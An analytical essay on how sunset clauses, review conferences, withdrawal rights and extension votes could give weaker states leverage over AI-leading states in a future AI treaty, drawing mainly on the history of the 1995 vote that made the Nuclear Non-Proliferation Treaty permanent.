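# Review conferences, expiry dates and withdrawal rights as leverage over AI-leading states

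## What the clauses do and when they give leverage

International agreements usually contain rules about how long they last and how a party may leave. A sunset clause ends an agreement, or one duty within it, on a set date unless the parties renew it. An extension vote lets the parties decide whether the agreement continues, and for how long. At a review conference, typically held every few years, the parties judge how well each has kept its promises. A withdrawal clause lets a single party leave, usually after giving notice and stating its reasons. Together, these clauses determine the default outcome, which is what happens if the parties agree on nothing. The default outcome affects leverage, the ability to win a concession by credibly threatening an outcome that the other side likes less than conceding.

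Governments may one day negotiate a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence, and the clauses would matter there because the parties would be so unequal. The AI-leading states, whose developers build the most capable systems, are currently the United States and, some months behind it, China. A treaty might require them to keep the training or use of their systems within agreed limits, admit inspectors to data centres and laboratories, and share the benefits with everyone else. No such treaty is in force. If one is agreed, it will probably require more of the weaker parties at first and leave the leaders' duties for later. The weaker parties, which lack the leaders' capability and their economic and military weight, would then need a way to get the leaders to fulfil those duties, and no court could compel the United States or China to do so.

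The closest precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It too divided its members into a few states with a dangerous technology and many without it, and it included a review clause, a withdrawal clause and a provision for a vote on whether to extend it.

### The NPT bargain and its three clauses

On 1 July 1968 the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and more than 50 other countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (National Security Archive, 2008, *The Impulse towards a Safer World*). American experts had feared that more than ten other countries could build nuclear weapons within a decade. Bunn (1994), who had worked on the treaty as a lawyer for the American government, described it in *The NPT and Options for Its Extension in 1995* as a compromise with three elements. The non-nuclear states promised not to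 acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear activities. The five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) could keep their weapons for the time being, but promised not to transfer them to anyone and, in Article VI, to "negotiate in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. All parties agreed to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy and to export nuclear material to non-nuclear states only under safeguards.

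The NPT's two main promises differ in timing and in how easily anyone can check them. A non-nuclear state gives up nuclear weapons when it joins, and inspectors can look for violations. A nuclear power promises to negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline for a result. The treaty contains no formal penalties. Koremenos (2011), a political scientist who studies treaty design, treats the NPT as a striking case of states deliberately leaving out punishment on the understanding that it could follow anyway. That prospect puts some pressure on a small state with a secret weapons programme, but it is much harder to say who would punish a nuclear power for disarming slowly.

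Article VIII.3 provides for a conference every five years to review how the treaty is operating. The non-nuclear states can use it to raise the nuclear powers' record, but the conference cannot limit the treaty's duration without a formal amendment, a point that Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, cite from earlier work by Bunn and colleagues. If a review conference ends in disagreement, every party's obligations stay the same.

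By 1994 the parties had held four of these conferences, and at each one non-nuclear states pressed, with little success, for an end to nuclear testing, a halt to weapons production and cuts in arsenals. A test ban, a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons and a no-first-use agreement had headed the agenda of the Geneva disarmament conference when Article VI took effect. They "got nowhere", Bunn wrote, and the United States did not propose the test ban and the production halt again until 1993. He also calculated that even after the full cuts of START I and START II, two treaties on long-range weapons, the United States and Russia would each have more strategic missile warheads than in 1970. This comparison somewhat understates their cuts, since it leaves out bombs carried by aircraft and the separate treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The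 Cold War would have slowed disarmament under any treaty text, but this record is still poor evidence that periodic review can by itself make strong states keep their commitments.

Article X.1 gives each party the right to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the United Nations Security Council, and state what the events are. The drafters took the core of this clause from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and added the requirements to notify the Security Council and state reasons. Nielsen and Simpson read the clause as letting the withdrawing state judge for itself whether its reasons suffice. The Security Council may review and judge those reasons, but the treaty gives it no veto.

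Several non-nuclear states wanted to tie this right to disarmament. Burma suggested that failure to carry out the disarmament article in good faith should be a ground for leaving. Nigeria proposed several grounds, including that the aims of the treaty "are being frustrated". Neither wording survived, but the final text does not prevent a state from calling broken disarmament promises an extraordinary event, and some non-nuclear states said during the negotiations that they might. A state that leaves does not end the treaty for anyone else. It gives up the treaty's benefits and may alarm its neighbours, while a nuclear power keeps its weapons and nearly all of its treaty partners.

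Article X.2 was different because it put the whole treaty in question. Twenty-five years after the NPT entered into force, a conference had to decide whether it would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all the parties, so an absent state counted in practice as a vote against. Bunn calculated that if four fifths of 170 parties attended, any proposal would need the votes of more than 60 per cent of those present.

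The phrase about periods allowed several designs. If the parties chose one additional fixed period, the treaty would stop at the end of it. Bunn thought there was a strong case that a second extension conference would be illegal, since the text provided for only one. Some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, the grouping of mostly developing countries that led the demand for disarmament, favoured a two-year extension if the nuclear powers had not agreed a test ban by 1995. On Bunn's reading, that could have ended the treaty in 1997. The parties could also choose a rolling extension, a chain of fixed periods. In the "red light" form, each period follows automatically unless a majority blocks it, while in the "green light" form each period needs a majority in favour. Undecided and absent states therefore help to continue the treaty under the red-light form and to end it under the green-light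 form. Bunn recommended the red-light form, with periods of 25 years, so that the treaty could continue without the non-nuclear states losing their bargaining position. The parties instead made the NPT permanent in 1995, an outcome that *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a study of American policy at the conference, attributes to the skill of the United States delegation.

### Where the 25-year term came from

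Neither superpower had wanted an extension vote. The first American draft, in 1965, provided for indefinite duration, and the first Soviet submission, in 1967, for "unlimited duration". American officials expected complaints and hoped that the review conferences would answer them. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, a history of how the treaty became permanent, quotes a background paper they wrote in February 1967 for the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the Geneva body that negotiated the text. In it, they predicted that non-nuclear countries would object to a treaty that had no time limit and set the nuclear powers no deadline for halting the arms race. The United States had told some allies that they could use the review after five years to ask whether the treaty was leading towards disarmament or "merely being a step to preserve nuclear monopoly".

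This did not satisfy the allies. Their objections were more about industry and security than about disarmament for its own sake. In January 1967 the planning director of the German foreign ministry told an American official of his "serious concern" that the treaty would make it harder for German industry to keep up with modern technology. Switzerland, which belonged to no alliance, argued that a permanent commitment was hardly conceivable in such a fast-changing field. Roberto Caracciolo, Italy's representative, warned against locking future generations into an "iron corset" that might burst.

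Security worries underlay the argument over the treaty's duration. An American briefing paper of April 1967, published by the National Security Archive as *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, traced all of Germany's problems with the treaty to one unspoken point: Bonn did not want to give up access to nuclear weapons "for all time" without progress on German reunification, which the Soviet Union opposed. According to Nielsen and Simpson, Bonn and Rome also wanted to keep open the possibility of a nuclear force under a European institution, feared that NATO might dissolve, and disliked the prospect of a world permanently split into nuclear haves and have-nots. Switzerland raised disarmament, saying in a note of late 1967 that non-nuclear states could not tie their hands indefinitely if the nuclear powers made no progress on limiting armaments.

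Italy turned these complaints into a proposal for a treaty that would last a fixed number of years and then renew for equal periods, except for any government that had given six months' notice that it was leaving. Each state would have had a regular chance to leave without giving a reason. The superpowers would not accept this. A declassified American paper in the National Security Archive gives the reasons: Moscow insisted that only a threat to a state's supreme interests could justify withdrawal, and early departures could prevent the treaty from achieving its basic purpose.

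The compromise kept the time limit. In Bunn's account, the drafters replaced individual withdrawal at the end of a period with a form of "group withdrawal". The parties could let the treaty end, but only for all of them together. The period became 25 years, perhaps because the nuclear age was about that old. Germany would have preferred five to ten years, and Tanzania complained that developing countries would spend a quarter of a century in "comparative technological backwardness". Italy tried to restore its exit clause, which drew an angry letter from Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, but it still voted for the draft.

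The superpowers gave way because Germany and Italy had leverage before they signed. Both were among the states most able to build a bomb, so a non-proliferation treaty without them would have been worth much less, and they could live without the treaty for some time. They used this leverage to secure a decision point a generation later. By then, as Onderco shows, they no longer needed it. American military assistance and security guarantees had eased their fears, and opinion about nuclear weapons had changed in several European countries, above all Germany. The Non-Aligned Movement inherited a clause that stronger states had won for other purposes.

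### Why states choose fixed terms

The best-known theory of such clauses treats them as insurance. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that expect to gain from an agreement but do not know how the gains will be divided. A cautious government may refuse to sign a permanent agreement because it could be stuck with a bad division. A limited term lets the parties see how the agreement works and then try to renegotiate the division. The more uncertain they are at the outset, the more attractive a limited term becomes.

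Noise, by which Koremenos means variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, weakens the case for renegotiation. For example, if a non-nuclear state's reactor industry has fallen behind after twenty years in the NPT, the cause may be inspections or bad management. If the parties cannot tell which, they have learned little about who gains from the treaty, and a renegotiation would be based on guesswork. In her case study of the NPT, Koremenos finds that the parties faced the kind of uncertainty her model describes and adopted the solution it predicts.

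A later article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), tested a version of the argument on a random sample of agreements. States used finite terms more often when uncertainty was high and when they were more averse to risk, and less often when such terms were burdensome. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) reports that the typical agreement in her sample has a finite duration, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and above 80 per cent of the economic ones. For security treaties, Onderco cites her figure of about half, with an average term of five years, so 25 years is long by comparison.

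The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is the clearest example of the mechanism. It set export quotas to hold up prices, and the quotas also determined each exporter's voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, did not. A limited term let both sides sign. Koremenos (2019) recounts in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and that Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent between the 1962 and 1983 agreements. She concludes that a short promise can be more credible than a permanent one, because each party still has an interest in keeping it until it expires.

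The coffee case is encouraging for weaker parties, but the African exporters came to each negotiation with more coffee to sell, inside the agreement or outside it. The expiry date gave them an occasion to turn this growth into larger quotas, and it would have given them little if their production had not grown. The same article describes a case in which short terms served the stronger side. The United States sold surplus farm produce to developing countries as food aid under a series of short agreements, and Koremenos notes that Washington could promise to continue the relationship, or threaten to end it, to pursue its foreign policy in the receiving country.

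Fixed terms also seem to make agreements quicker to conclude. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2014), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. This would be expected if states bargain harder over provisions that will bind them for longer. Because AI changes so fast, quicker negotiation could be a reason to choose a fixed term even if the term gave nobody any leverage.

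Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, doubt that uncertainty explains as much as Koremenos suggests. They reanalysed the data from her 2005 article and added a variable she had left out, whether the partners already had agreements with each other. States with such a history were more likely to set a time limit and less likely to include an exit clause or outside arbitration. The effect of uncertainty also depended on this history. These are correlations, but they suggest that a fixed term often reflects some confidence that the partners will still be cooperating when it ends. On this evidence, the AI-leading states, which are rivals with few earlier agreements in this field, would be more likely to ask for an exit clause than for an expiry date.

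Another difficulty in using these clauses against strong states is that a state expecting to grow more powerful may want them itself, according to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (Meyer 2010). Such a state could get better terms later, so it gives something up when it accepts provisions that make leaving harder. Before it joins, it will therefore often ask for a larger share of the benefits or for easier exit, for example through a withdrawal clause or a sunset clause. Koremenos's model assumes that no state knows who will benefit most, whereas in Meyer's argument one state has a fairly good idea and signs in return for flexible terms. An AI-leading state that expects its advantage to widen fits Meyer's description well. It might welcome an expiry date, and a weaker party should fear one, because the two would then bargain again with a larger gap between them.

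Fixed terms and exit rights can also cause an agreement to collapse. In the model in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025), the parties do not know at first whom an agreement favours. They find out as disputes arise and rulings favour one side, and the party that learns it is losing may leave. Wu (2024) argues that governments that terminate investment treaties are often threatening exit to renegotiate, and notes that new terms sometimes follow. Neither work implies that the dissatisfied party generally gets what it wants, which depends on how each side would fare without the agreement.

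### When a threat not to renew is worth something

A threat not to renew is credible only if the weaker side prefers the default outcome to renewal on unchanged terms. Even then, the leading state will not concede more to avoid the default than it would lose from it.

Suppose the leader values renewal at 100 and lapse at 40, and the weaker side values unchanged renewal at 30. The leader would lose 60 if the agreement lapsed. Whether this gives the weaker side leverage depends on how much the weaker side values lapse.

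If a lapse is worth 50 to the weaker side, that side is better off letting the agreement die than renewing it unchanged, and the leader has to take a threat to do so seriously. The weaker side needs a concession worth at least 20 to make renewal as good as a lapse, and the leader will give up to 60. If the weaker side gains a point for each point the leader gives up, any concession between 20 and 60 leaves both better off than a lapse, and splitting the gain evenly means a concession of 40. In practice, a concession may be worth more to the weaker side than the leader loses by making it. A leader might lose 5 by admitting inspectors, for example, while everyone else gains 25.

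If lapse is worth only 10 to the weaker side, refusing to renew would leave it 20 worse off. The leader can offer nothing, wait, and expect the agreement to continue, even though it would still lose 60 if the agreement lapsed. Hopeful accounts of treaty leverage tend to go wrong here because they show that the stronger side badly wants the agreement but don't consider what the weaker side would lose without it.

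In practice the leader may not know which of these situations it is in. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that the weaker side really prefers lapse. If it refuses any concession, it loses 60 times p on average, and if it offers the minimum of 20, it loses 20 for certain. The offer makes sense only if p is at least one third. A bluff can therefore succeed, but only if the leader thinks the threat is fairly likely to be real, and a weaker party that everyone knows depends on the agreement will struggle to convince it.

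Voting complicates matters because the weaker parties do not all want the same thing. Suppose a green-light treaty has 100 parties, five of them leaders, and that 40 of the others would gain from a lapse while 55 would lose. Renewal passes by 60 votes to 40, and the leaders need not concede anything to the 40. Bunn saw this division among the non-nuclear states before 1995. He expected the extension vote to give them "real bargaining leverage" over the nuclear powers for the first time since they joined. But he also wrote that many of them stood to lose the assurance that a rival would not build the bomb, and easier access to nuclear supplies, which he called extraordinarily important to most countries. He warned that some states might start planning for weapons of their own if the treaty looked likely to end. A state with a nervous neighbour would be near the bottom of the scale in the example,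 with a lapse worth 10 or less.

Leaders can also change the default outcome. The main exporters of nuclear material and equipment coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Bunn observed that if they announced that their restrictions would outlast the NPT, some developing countries would see less point in ending it. In the numerical example, such a move might cut the value of lapse to the weaker side from 50 to 25, below the 30 it gets from unchanged renewal. The weaker side could then no longer credibly threaten to let the treaty lapse, even though the leader had conceded nothing. A weaker party can raise the value of lapse to itself by finding another supplier or ally before the vote.

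Applying the test only to renewal and lapse can miss a smaller kind of pressure. Bunn thought that a narrow victory for indefinite extension might be counterproductive, because the losers could go home angry or even withdraw. A leader may therefore value a willing renewal at, say, 100 and a resented one at 85. The weaker parties lose very little by resenting a renewal, so their threat to do so is believable, but the leader would concede at most 15 to avoid it.

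The three NPT clauses give quite different results on this test. If a review fails, the treaty continues by default, so the leader loses only some reputation. If one state withdraws, the treaty continues without it, which is serious if that state is about to build a bomb but otherwise mostly a loss to the state itself. Parties could threaten the nuclear powers with the loss of the whole treaty only through the extension vote, and only if enough of them preferred that loss to the treaty they had.

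Governments do not publish such valuations, so the evidence has to come from what alternatives the weaker party had arranged before the deadline, what the stronger party offered to avoid a lapse, and how each fared when an agreement did end.

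## The 1995 vote to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent

The conference to decide the NPT's future opened in New York on 17 April 1995 and made the treaty permanent on 11 May. Alongside that decision, the parties adopted a list of disarmament and non-proliferation goals, a plan for more thorough reviews and a resolution on the Middle East. The non-nuclear states received these three texts in return for giving up the extension vote.

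### The options and the default outcome

Article X.2 let the parties choose between an indefinite extension and one or more fixed periods. Shortly before the conference, Peter Goosen, the South African foreign ministry's nuclear specialist, drew a chart of five ways to extend the treaty. His colleague Jean du Preez reproduces the chart in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026). The options differ mainly in what would happen the next time the parties failed to agree.

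| Option | Outcome if the parties later agree on nothing |
|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | The treaty continues |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends with the period |
| Successive periods, automatic | The next period begins |
| Successive periods, each needing a positive vote | The treaty ends |
| Successive periods with conditions | Depends on whether the parties have met the conditions, such as progress on disarmament |

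Bunn called the automatic version "red light" and the positive-vote version "green light". Du Preez uses the two names the other way round.

Making each renewal depend on a positive vote or on conditions would have given the non-nuclear states the most leverage, because the nuclear powers would have had to win a majority again each time. It would also have put the treaty at the greatest risk. Grigory Berdennikov, a Russian negotiator in 1995, raised this objection at a 2018 meeting of former delegates in Rotterdam, transcribed in *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020). He was almost sure that a 25-year extension would have ended the treaty in 2020. He also doubted that a series of extension periods was legal, although the words "period or periods" in Article X.2 seem to allow one.

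None of the five options would have ended the treaty in 1995, and the parties argued over how long to extend it and on what terms. The option closest to ending it was a very short fixed extension, which would have set an end date a few years away. A state could therefore use its vote only to threaten a shorter or less certain extension. Nabil Fahmy, who advised Egypt's foreign minister at the conference, said in Rotterdam that he had seen no chance of the parties refusing to extend the treaty at all.

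Article X.2 also did not specify what would happen if no extension proposal won the required majority of all the parties, which was possible with several proposals competing. On one reading, the treaty would have stayed in force while the conference adjourned and tried again, because the article required the parties to make a decision after 25 years but did not provide for the treaty to expire if they failed. On another, the parties had consented to only 25 years, so any of them could have treated its obligations as over. The first reading seems to fit the text better, and it would have made deadlock a fairly weak threat. But nobody could be sure it was right, so a government that relied on the treaty to restrain a neighbour had good reason to avoid deadlock.

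### Before the conference

The nuclear powers' first problem was low attendance. Barely half of the parties took part in the preparatory meeting of September 1994, according to Onderco and Nuti. At that turnout, indefinite extension would have needed the support of nearly every government present, because an absent state in effect voted against. Western diplomats were reporting home that they did not have the votes.

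Members of the Non-Aligned Movement were meanwhile proposing to extend the treaty by 25-year periods, with or without a vote between periods. *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), which the British disarmament group the Acronym Institute published four months after the conference, records the disarmament demands they shared in September 1994. These included a target date for eliminating all nuclear weapons, a test ban by 1995, a ban on fissile material that would cover existing stocks, and legally binding security assurances, meaning promises by the nuclear powers not to attack or threaten non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons.

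The United States, Britain, France and Russia responded by lobbying governments one at a time. Michael Weston, who led the British delegation, called it the most extensive lobbying campaign he had ever known. Joseph Pilat, an adviser to the American delegation, recalled that moving the conference from Geneva to New York was also deliberate. The move brought in more states and reduced the influence of Geneva's disarmament ambassadors. Weston and his American counterpart, Thomas Graham, told the Rotterdam meeting that they aimed to stop the Non-Aligned Movement from agreeing on a single position. This was much easier than winning over the movement as a whole.

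For a few months in early 1995 such a position seemed possible. The chair of the September meeting had asked South Africa for a legal analysis of the options, and Goosen presented it in January. It added a third option to the two that the non-aligned states had proposed. Under this option, the treaty would be extended for an endless series of fixed periods, with a positive vote required before each. Several delegations liked this, du Preez writes, because the treaty could last forever while the non-nuclear states kept a recurring chance to press for disarmament. Many of them wrongly took it for South Africa's own policy. In February du Preez recommended the option, with 15-year periods, in a memorandum to the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, but Nzo never formally approved the memorandum.

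South Africa's standing under Nelson Mandela could have helped the Non-Aligned Movement unite behind a rolling extension, but the movement's leading members wanted different things. According to the Acronym Institute, most of them thought 25-year periods were hardly better than a permanent extension. Nigeria thought it could get a term of 10 to 15 years, Venezuela had its own version of the 25-year plan, and Egypt was preoccupied with Israel. South Africa had only just joined the movement, and one non-aligned diplomat found its approach "too pushy".

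Then South Africa changed course. Bill Clinton and the recently retired general Colin Powell had each written to Mandela in February asking him to support indefinite extension, and their letters led to a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April. According to du Preez, who was there, Nzo preferred a limited extension and his adviser Abdul Minty a single fixed period. Thabo Mbeki, the deputy president, overruled both. He thought the treaty too important to put at risk and compared freedom from nuclear annihilation to a basic human right. South Africa would support indefinite extension without conditions and propose a set of principles that carried moral weight. Goosen and du Preez wrote the first draft of the principles overnight.

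Participants disagree about where the idea of principles came from. Sven Jurschewsky, the official in charge of Canada's strategy, traced it to a conversation with Goosen at a pool table in an English country house. Minty replied that the diplomats had no authority for such talks and that the principles emerged from a debate he had led within the South African government.

South Africa's motive is also uncertain. Du Preez found no evidence that American pressure had moved Mbeki. The Acronym Institute puts more weight on commerce, because the larger nuclear powers had implied that a short or insecure treaty would end nuclear cooperation, and South Africa had its own nuclear industry. Minty gave a security reason. If the treaty had an end date, a state could quietly prepare to build weapons once it expired, and African governments wanted their continent to be permanently free of nuclear weapons.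 Both motives imply that South Africa expected to lose if the treaty became less secure, and so did not want to threaten that outcome.

### The conference in New York

Nzo announced the new position on 19 April. He said that ending the treaty, whether through conditions or a fixed period, was not acceptable. He also opposed deciding by a simple majority, which he thought would weaken the treaty. The principles would not amend the treaty, but every later review conference could use them as a "yardstick" for what the parties had achieved.

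This suited the conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka. He had favoured a rolling extension of 25 years and, above all, an outcome that did not split the parties. Graham had told him repeatedly that the United States would vote only for indefinite extension and would be happy to win by one vote. Nzo's proposal let Dhanapala give the Americans indefinite extension while giving the other parties something too. He took it to a private group of about 25 delegations, so most of the parties had no say in the wording. The group went through 11 drafts and settled the text of the principles on 3 May.

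While this group was at work, the Non-Aligned Movement's ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April in a last attempt to agree on a common position. The leadership had finally agreed to back a rolling extension in its most automatic form, but Benin led the opposition with support from many other African members, and the proposal failed. Berdennikov recalled that the meeting's final declaration referred only to extending the treaty, without specifying how. His delegation concluded that indefinite extension was now within reach.

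Canada had begun collecting signatures for a three-line resolution to extend the treaty indefinitely. Its ambassador, Chris Westdal, took the draft round the bars of the United Nations and approached delegates one by one. Canada tabled the resolution on 5 May with 104 signatures, or 103 by du Preez's count. Mexico and Indonesia proposed rival texts. Mexico's also extended the treaty indefinitely but attached recommendations on disarmament, which Western delegations regarded as conditions. Indonesia, which chaired the Non-Aligned Movement, proposed a rolling 25-year extension on behalf of a smaller group of like-minded states.

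None of the three went to a vote. Dhanapala and his adviser Ben Sanders found wording in which the conference decided that a majority existed for indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely. A government that disliked the result could still accept this as a statement of fact. Fahmy had told Dhanapala that Egypt would object to the word "consensus" but could accept "without a vote". On 11 May Dhanapala asked for objections and, as Graham remembered it, brought down his gavel almost at once. Eleven states then spoke against the decision and eleven in favour, as arranged beforehand. By the Acronym Institute's count, 174 of the 178 parties took part and did not formally oppose the decision.

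### Whether the nuclear powers could have lost a vote

A majority was 88 of the 175 parties that du Preez counts, or 90 of the 178 that the Acronym Institute counts. Canada's list had 103 or 104 signatures, more than either figure. Two advocacy groups, the Campaign for the NPT and the Nuclear Age Foundation, surveyed what delegations and the Non-Aligned Movement had said at the conference. They found only 63 to 73 delegations in favour of unconditional indefinite extension, at least 15 short of a majority, and about 92 that preferred something else or had not decided.

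Du Preez thinks that a vote could have gone the other way. Many signatories, especially non-aligned ones, privately admitted to the South Africans that they had no instructions from their capitals. He believes that most members of the Non-Aligned Movement would have voted for 25-year periods or for the scheme in Goosen's legal opinion. Berdennikov disagreed, saying that after the Canadian proposal "it was all done". Harald Müller, an academic on the German delegation, thought that Westdal had his majority by the end of the second week.

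Some of the gap between the counts may reflect timing. Delegations usually make their general statements early in a conference, so many would have spoken before the Bandung meeting failed and before anyone had seen the final principles. A state could have argued for a rolling extension in April and signed Canada's list in May without acting in bad faith. The 92 were also not a bloc, and would have had to settle on one alternative, which the non-aligned states had failed to do in eight months.

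Du Preez also argues that Canada did not make its list public and that many signatories would have withdrawn their support in an open vote, which is harder to accept. Müller recalled that the majority was on record once Canada had tabled the resolution with its signatures. The non-aligned states had also demanded a secret ballot, which made the nuclear powers nervous. In an open vote, a small state would have had to break its word in front of the governments that had lobbied it.

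A secret ballot would have been more dangerous. William Potter, an American academic who sat with the delegation of Kyrgyzstan, doubted that all the pledges would have held in secret. The parties did not adopt their rules of procedure until 10 May, so for most of the conference nobody knew how a vote would work. Müller said that lawyers in the German foreign ministry had questioned whether voting without an agreed rule was legal, and that a side expecting to lose could have used the lack of a rule to obstruct the vote.

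Indefinite extension would probably have won a vote after 5 May, though by a smaller margin than the signatures suggest if the ballot had been secret. But the signatures also depended on the other texts. In Rotterdam, Onderco asked why the majority had not abandoned the talks on principles and passed the extension alone. Jurschewsky answered that the signatures were worth little by themselves, because governments had signed expecting to get the principles as well, and dropping them would have been a lie. Graham added that the United States had committed itself to South Africa. The Acronym Institute estimates that as many as a third of the parties might have refused to agree without the accompanying decisions. The signatures are therefore good evidence that a majority would accept permanence as part of a bargain, but much weaker evidence that it would have done so without the other decisions.

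### What the parties adopted

Decision 1 kept the five-yearly review conferences, which would now identify areas for future progress as well as judge the past. A preparatory committee would normally meet for ten working days in each of the three years before a conference to consider the treaty's substance as well as procedure. Indonesia had pressed for the committee to discuss substance. Its ambassador, Nugroho Wisnamurti, asked Graham to give him "a crumb", and Graham agreed on the spot without instructions from Washington. Russia worried that the preparatory meetings would turn into negotiations, but accepted them as part of the deal. The new process gave the non-nuclear states more occasions to question the nuclear powers, but no new recourse if the answers were unsatisfactory.

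Decision 2 contained the Principles and Objectives. It called on all states outside the NPT to join, encouraged more nuclear-weapon-free zones and set out a "programme of action" on disarmament with three parts:

- The parties would complete a comprehensive test ban no later than 1996, and until it took effect the nuclear powers would exercise "utmost restraint".
- Negotiators would start work at once on a treaty against producing fissile material for weapons, and conclude it early.
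- The nuclear powers would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut nuclear arsenals worldwide, with complete elimination as the "ultimate goal".

Under the decision, further steps on security assurances could take the form of a legally binding instrument. Parts of the decision placed more demands on other states than on the nuclear powers. Exporters were to make new nuclear supplies conditional on international inspection of all the recipient's nuclear activities, a rule that was aimed at India, Pakistan and Israel. The International Atomic Energy Agency was to become better at finding undeclared activities. Non-nuclear parties were to receive preferential treatment in peaceful nuclear cooperation.

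Decision 3 made the treaty permanent. It was short, and its preamble referred to the other two decisions. Indonesia had helped to strengthen that link after the failure in Bandung.

The resolution on the Middle East was a separate text. It called on states in the region that had not joined the NPT to do so, without naming Israel, and asked for practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored it as the treaty's depositaries, the governments that formally keep its documents.

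### Keeping out timetables and conditions

Russia would not have accepted a timetable for disarmament. Berdennikov said that if the non-aligned states had insisted on one, there would have been no agreed principles, and the conference would have voted on everything. Weston said that Britain took the same position. The adopted principles committed both governments to little, since they contained no deadline for reducing or eliminating weapons.

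The only firm date was 1996, for the test ban. The Acronym Institute attributes this date to heavy pressure on France and to Mexico's persistence. Mexico had also wanted the nuclear powers to refrain from testing until the ban entered into force, but France and China got this reduced to "utmost restraint". British officials said afterwards that everyone in New York had understood this to mean that China would carry on testing and France was leaving its options open. One representative from the Non-Aligned Movement thought it should have held out for a moratorium.

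Other passages were similarly loose. The Western nuclear powers failed to keep out a reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, but the text called this an "ultimate goal", which can mean either the most important aim or one for the distant future. The same sentence included general and complete disarmament by all states, which let the nuclear powers argue that their own disarmament had to wait for everyone else's. South Africa's first draft would have put nuclear material from military programmes under international safeguards once it moved to peaceful use. The nuclear powers had the timing changed to "as soon as practicable" and the commitment placed within voluntary agreements.

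They were just as careful about any link between these promises and the extension. If the treaty's duration had depended on carrying out the principles, a broken promise could have reopened the question of whether the treaty continued. A draft listed the three decisions on one line, but the final version gave each its own line so that nobody would read the extension as conditional on the other two.

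The argument over what this meant began the same day, 11 May. Graham told reporters that the extension was "legally binding", whereas the principles and the new review process were "politically binding". Wisnamurti had stressed that the three decisions were equally important and formed a package. Iran's ambassador, Sirous Nasseri, went further, calling it a "conditional indefinite extension" because the other decisions had made it possible to avoid a vote. Egypt also counted the Middle East resolution as part of the package. Dhanapala dismissed the distinction between legally and politically binding decisions and said that what mattered was a balanced agreement that the parties were committed to carry out.

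The text supports Graham's reading, because nothing in Decision 3 suspends the extension if the nuclear powers fail to disarm. Wisnamurti and Nasseri were describing the bargain, and the participants' accounts largely support them. Graham himself, by then long retired, said in Rotterdam that the Middle East resolution was part of the extension package and "binding on all parties". But a state that saw the extension as part of a package had no procedure for revoking its consent to the extension, so the treaty would now continue by default after any broken promise.

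### Where the leverage went

The non-nuclear states lost much of their leverage because they wanted different things. Potter recalled that the important result for Kyrgyzstan was attention to the environmental damage from uranium mining, and that many smaller delegations cared more about such issues than about how long the treaty lasted. Others feared the alternative to a permanent treaty. Graham described a session for African ambassadors where an adviser read out a Nigerian statement suggesting that every country should have nuclear weapons for a few years to see if it liked them. He said about 20 ambassadors then lined up to ask how they could sign up for indefinite extension. Graham was on the winning side, but his story fits Bunn's expectation that many non-nuclear states would lose more than they gained if the treaty lapsed.

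Washington also dealt with the most troublesome governments separately. Clinton wrote to President Suharto of Indonesia that the United States would look favourably on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia, which it had often refused to do before. Indonesian officials still told Graham that the conference would adopt rolling 25-year periods.

In Mexico's case, the White House targeted the ambassador, Miguel Marín Bosch, who had long pressed for disarmament and could have rallied other delegations. According to Graham, Clinton personally asked President Ernesto Zedillo to remove him, and Zedillo agreed without saying when. Marín Bosch stayed until the end of the conference and later became consul general in Barcelona. Mexico was in no position to resist American pressure, because in January Clinton had committed up to $20 billion to rescue the peso. The Acronym Institute describes Mexico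 as caught between the currency crisis and American insistence on indefinite extension. The United States would hardly have needed to make an explicit threat over the loans.

It is unclear how much difference this made. Mexico warned the Americans that it would table its resolution, then did so without seeking sponsors. Graham inferred that it had only wanted its views on record, but Mexico would have done the same if it had promised to restrain its ambassador. The Acronym Institute reports that many non-aligned delegates found Mexico's recommendations attractive, and asks what would have happened if Mexico had circulated them while Canada was still collecting signatures. Some of Canada's sponsors might then have preferred to attach stronger terms to the extension.

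Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, had promoted the 25-year extension from the start. The White House contacted his government, and he left in the last week of the conference as Venezuela agreed to indefinite extension. Graham did not think Taylhardat could have changed the outcome. He said Taylhardat was the only Latin American ambassador who had not come to support indefinite extension, and that having all 33 in favor was better than having 32.

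Egypt did better than any of them, although it too had concluded early that it could not stop the extension. It noticed that the nuclear powers now wanted an extension without a vote, not just a majority. Egypt wanted a resolution on the Middle East that dealt with Israel, which had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty. When the Americans offered to let the extension pass without a vote and to hold a separate vote on the Middle East text, Fahmy replied that the conference would vote on both or on neither. His instructions were to call for a vote on the extension if necessary, and to vote no.

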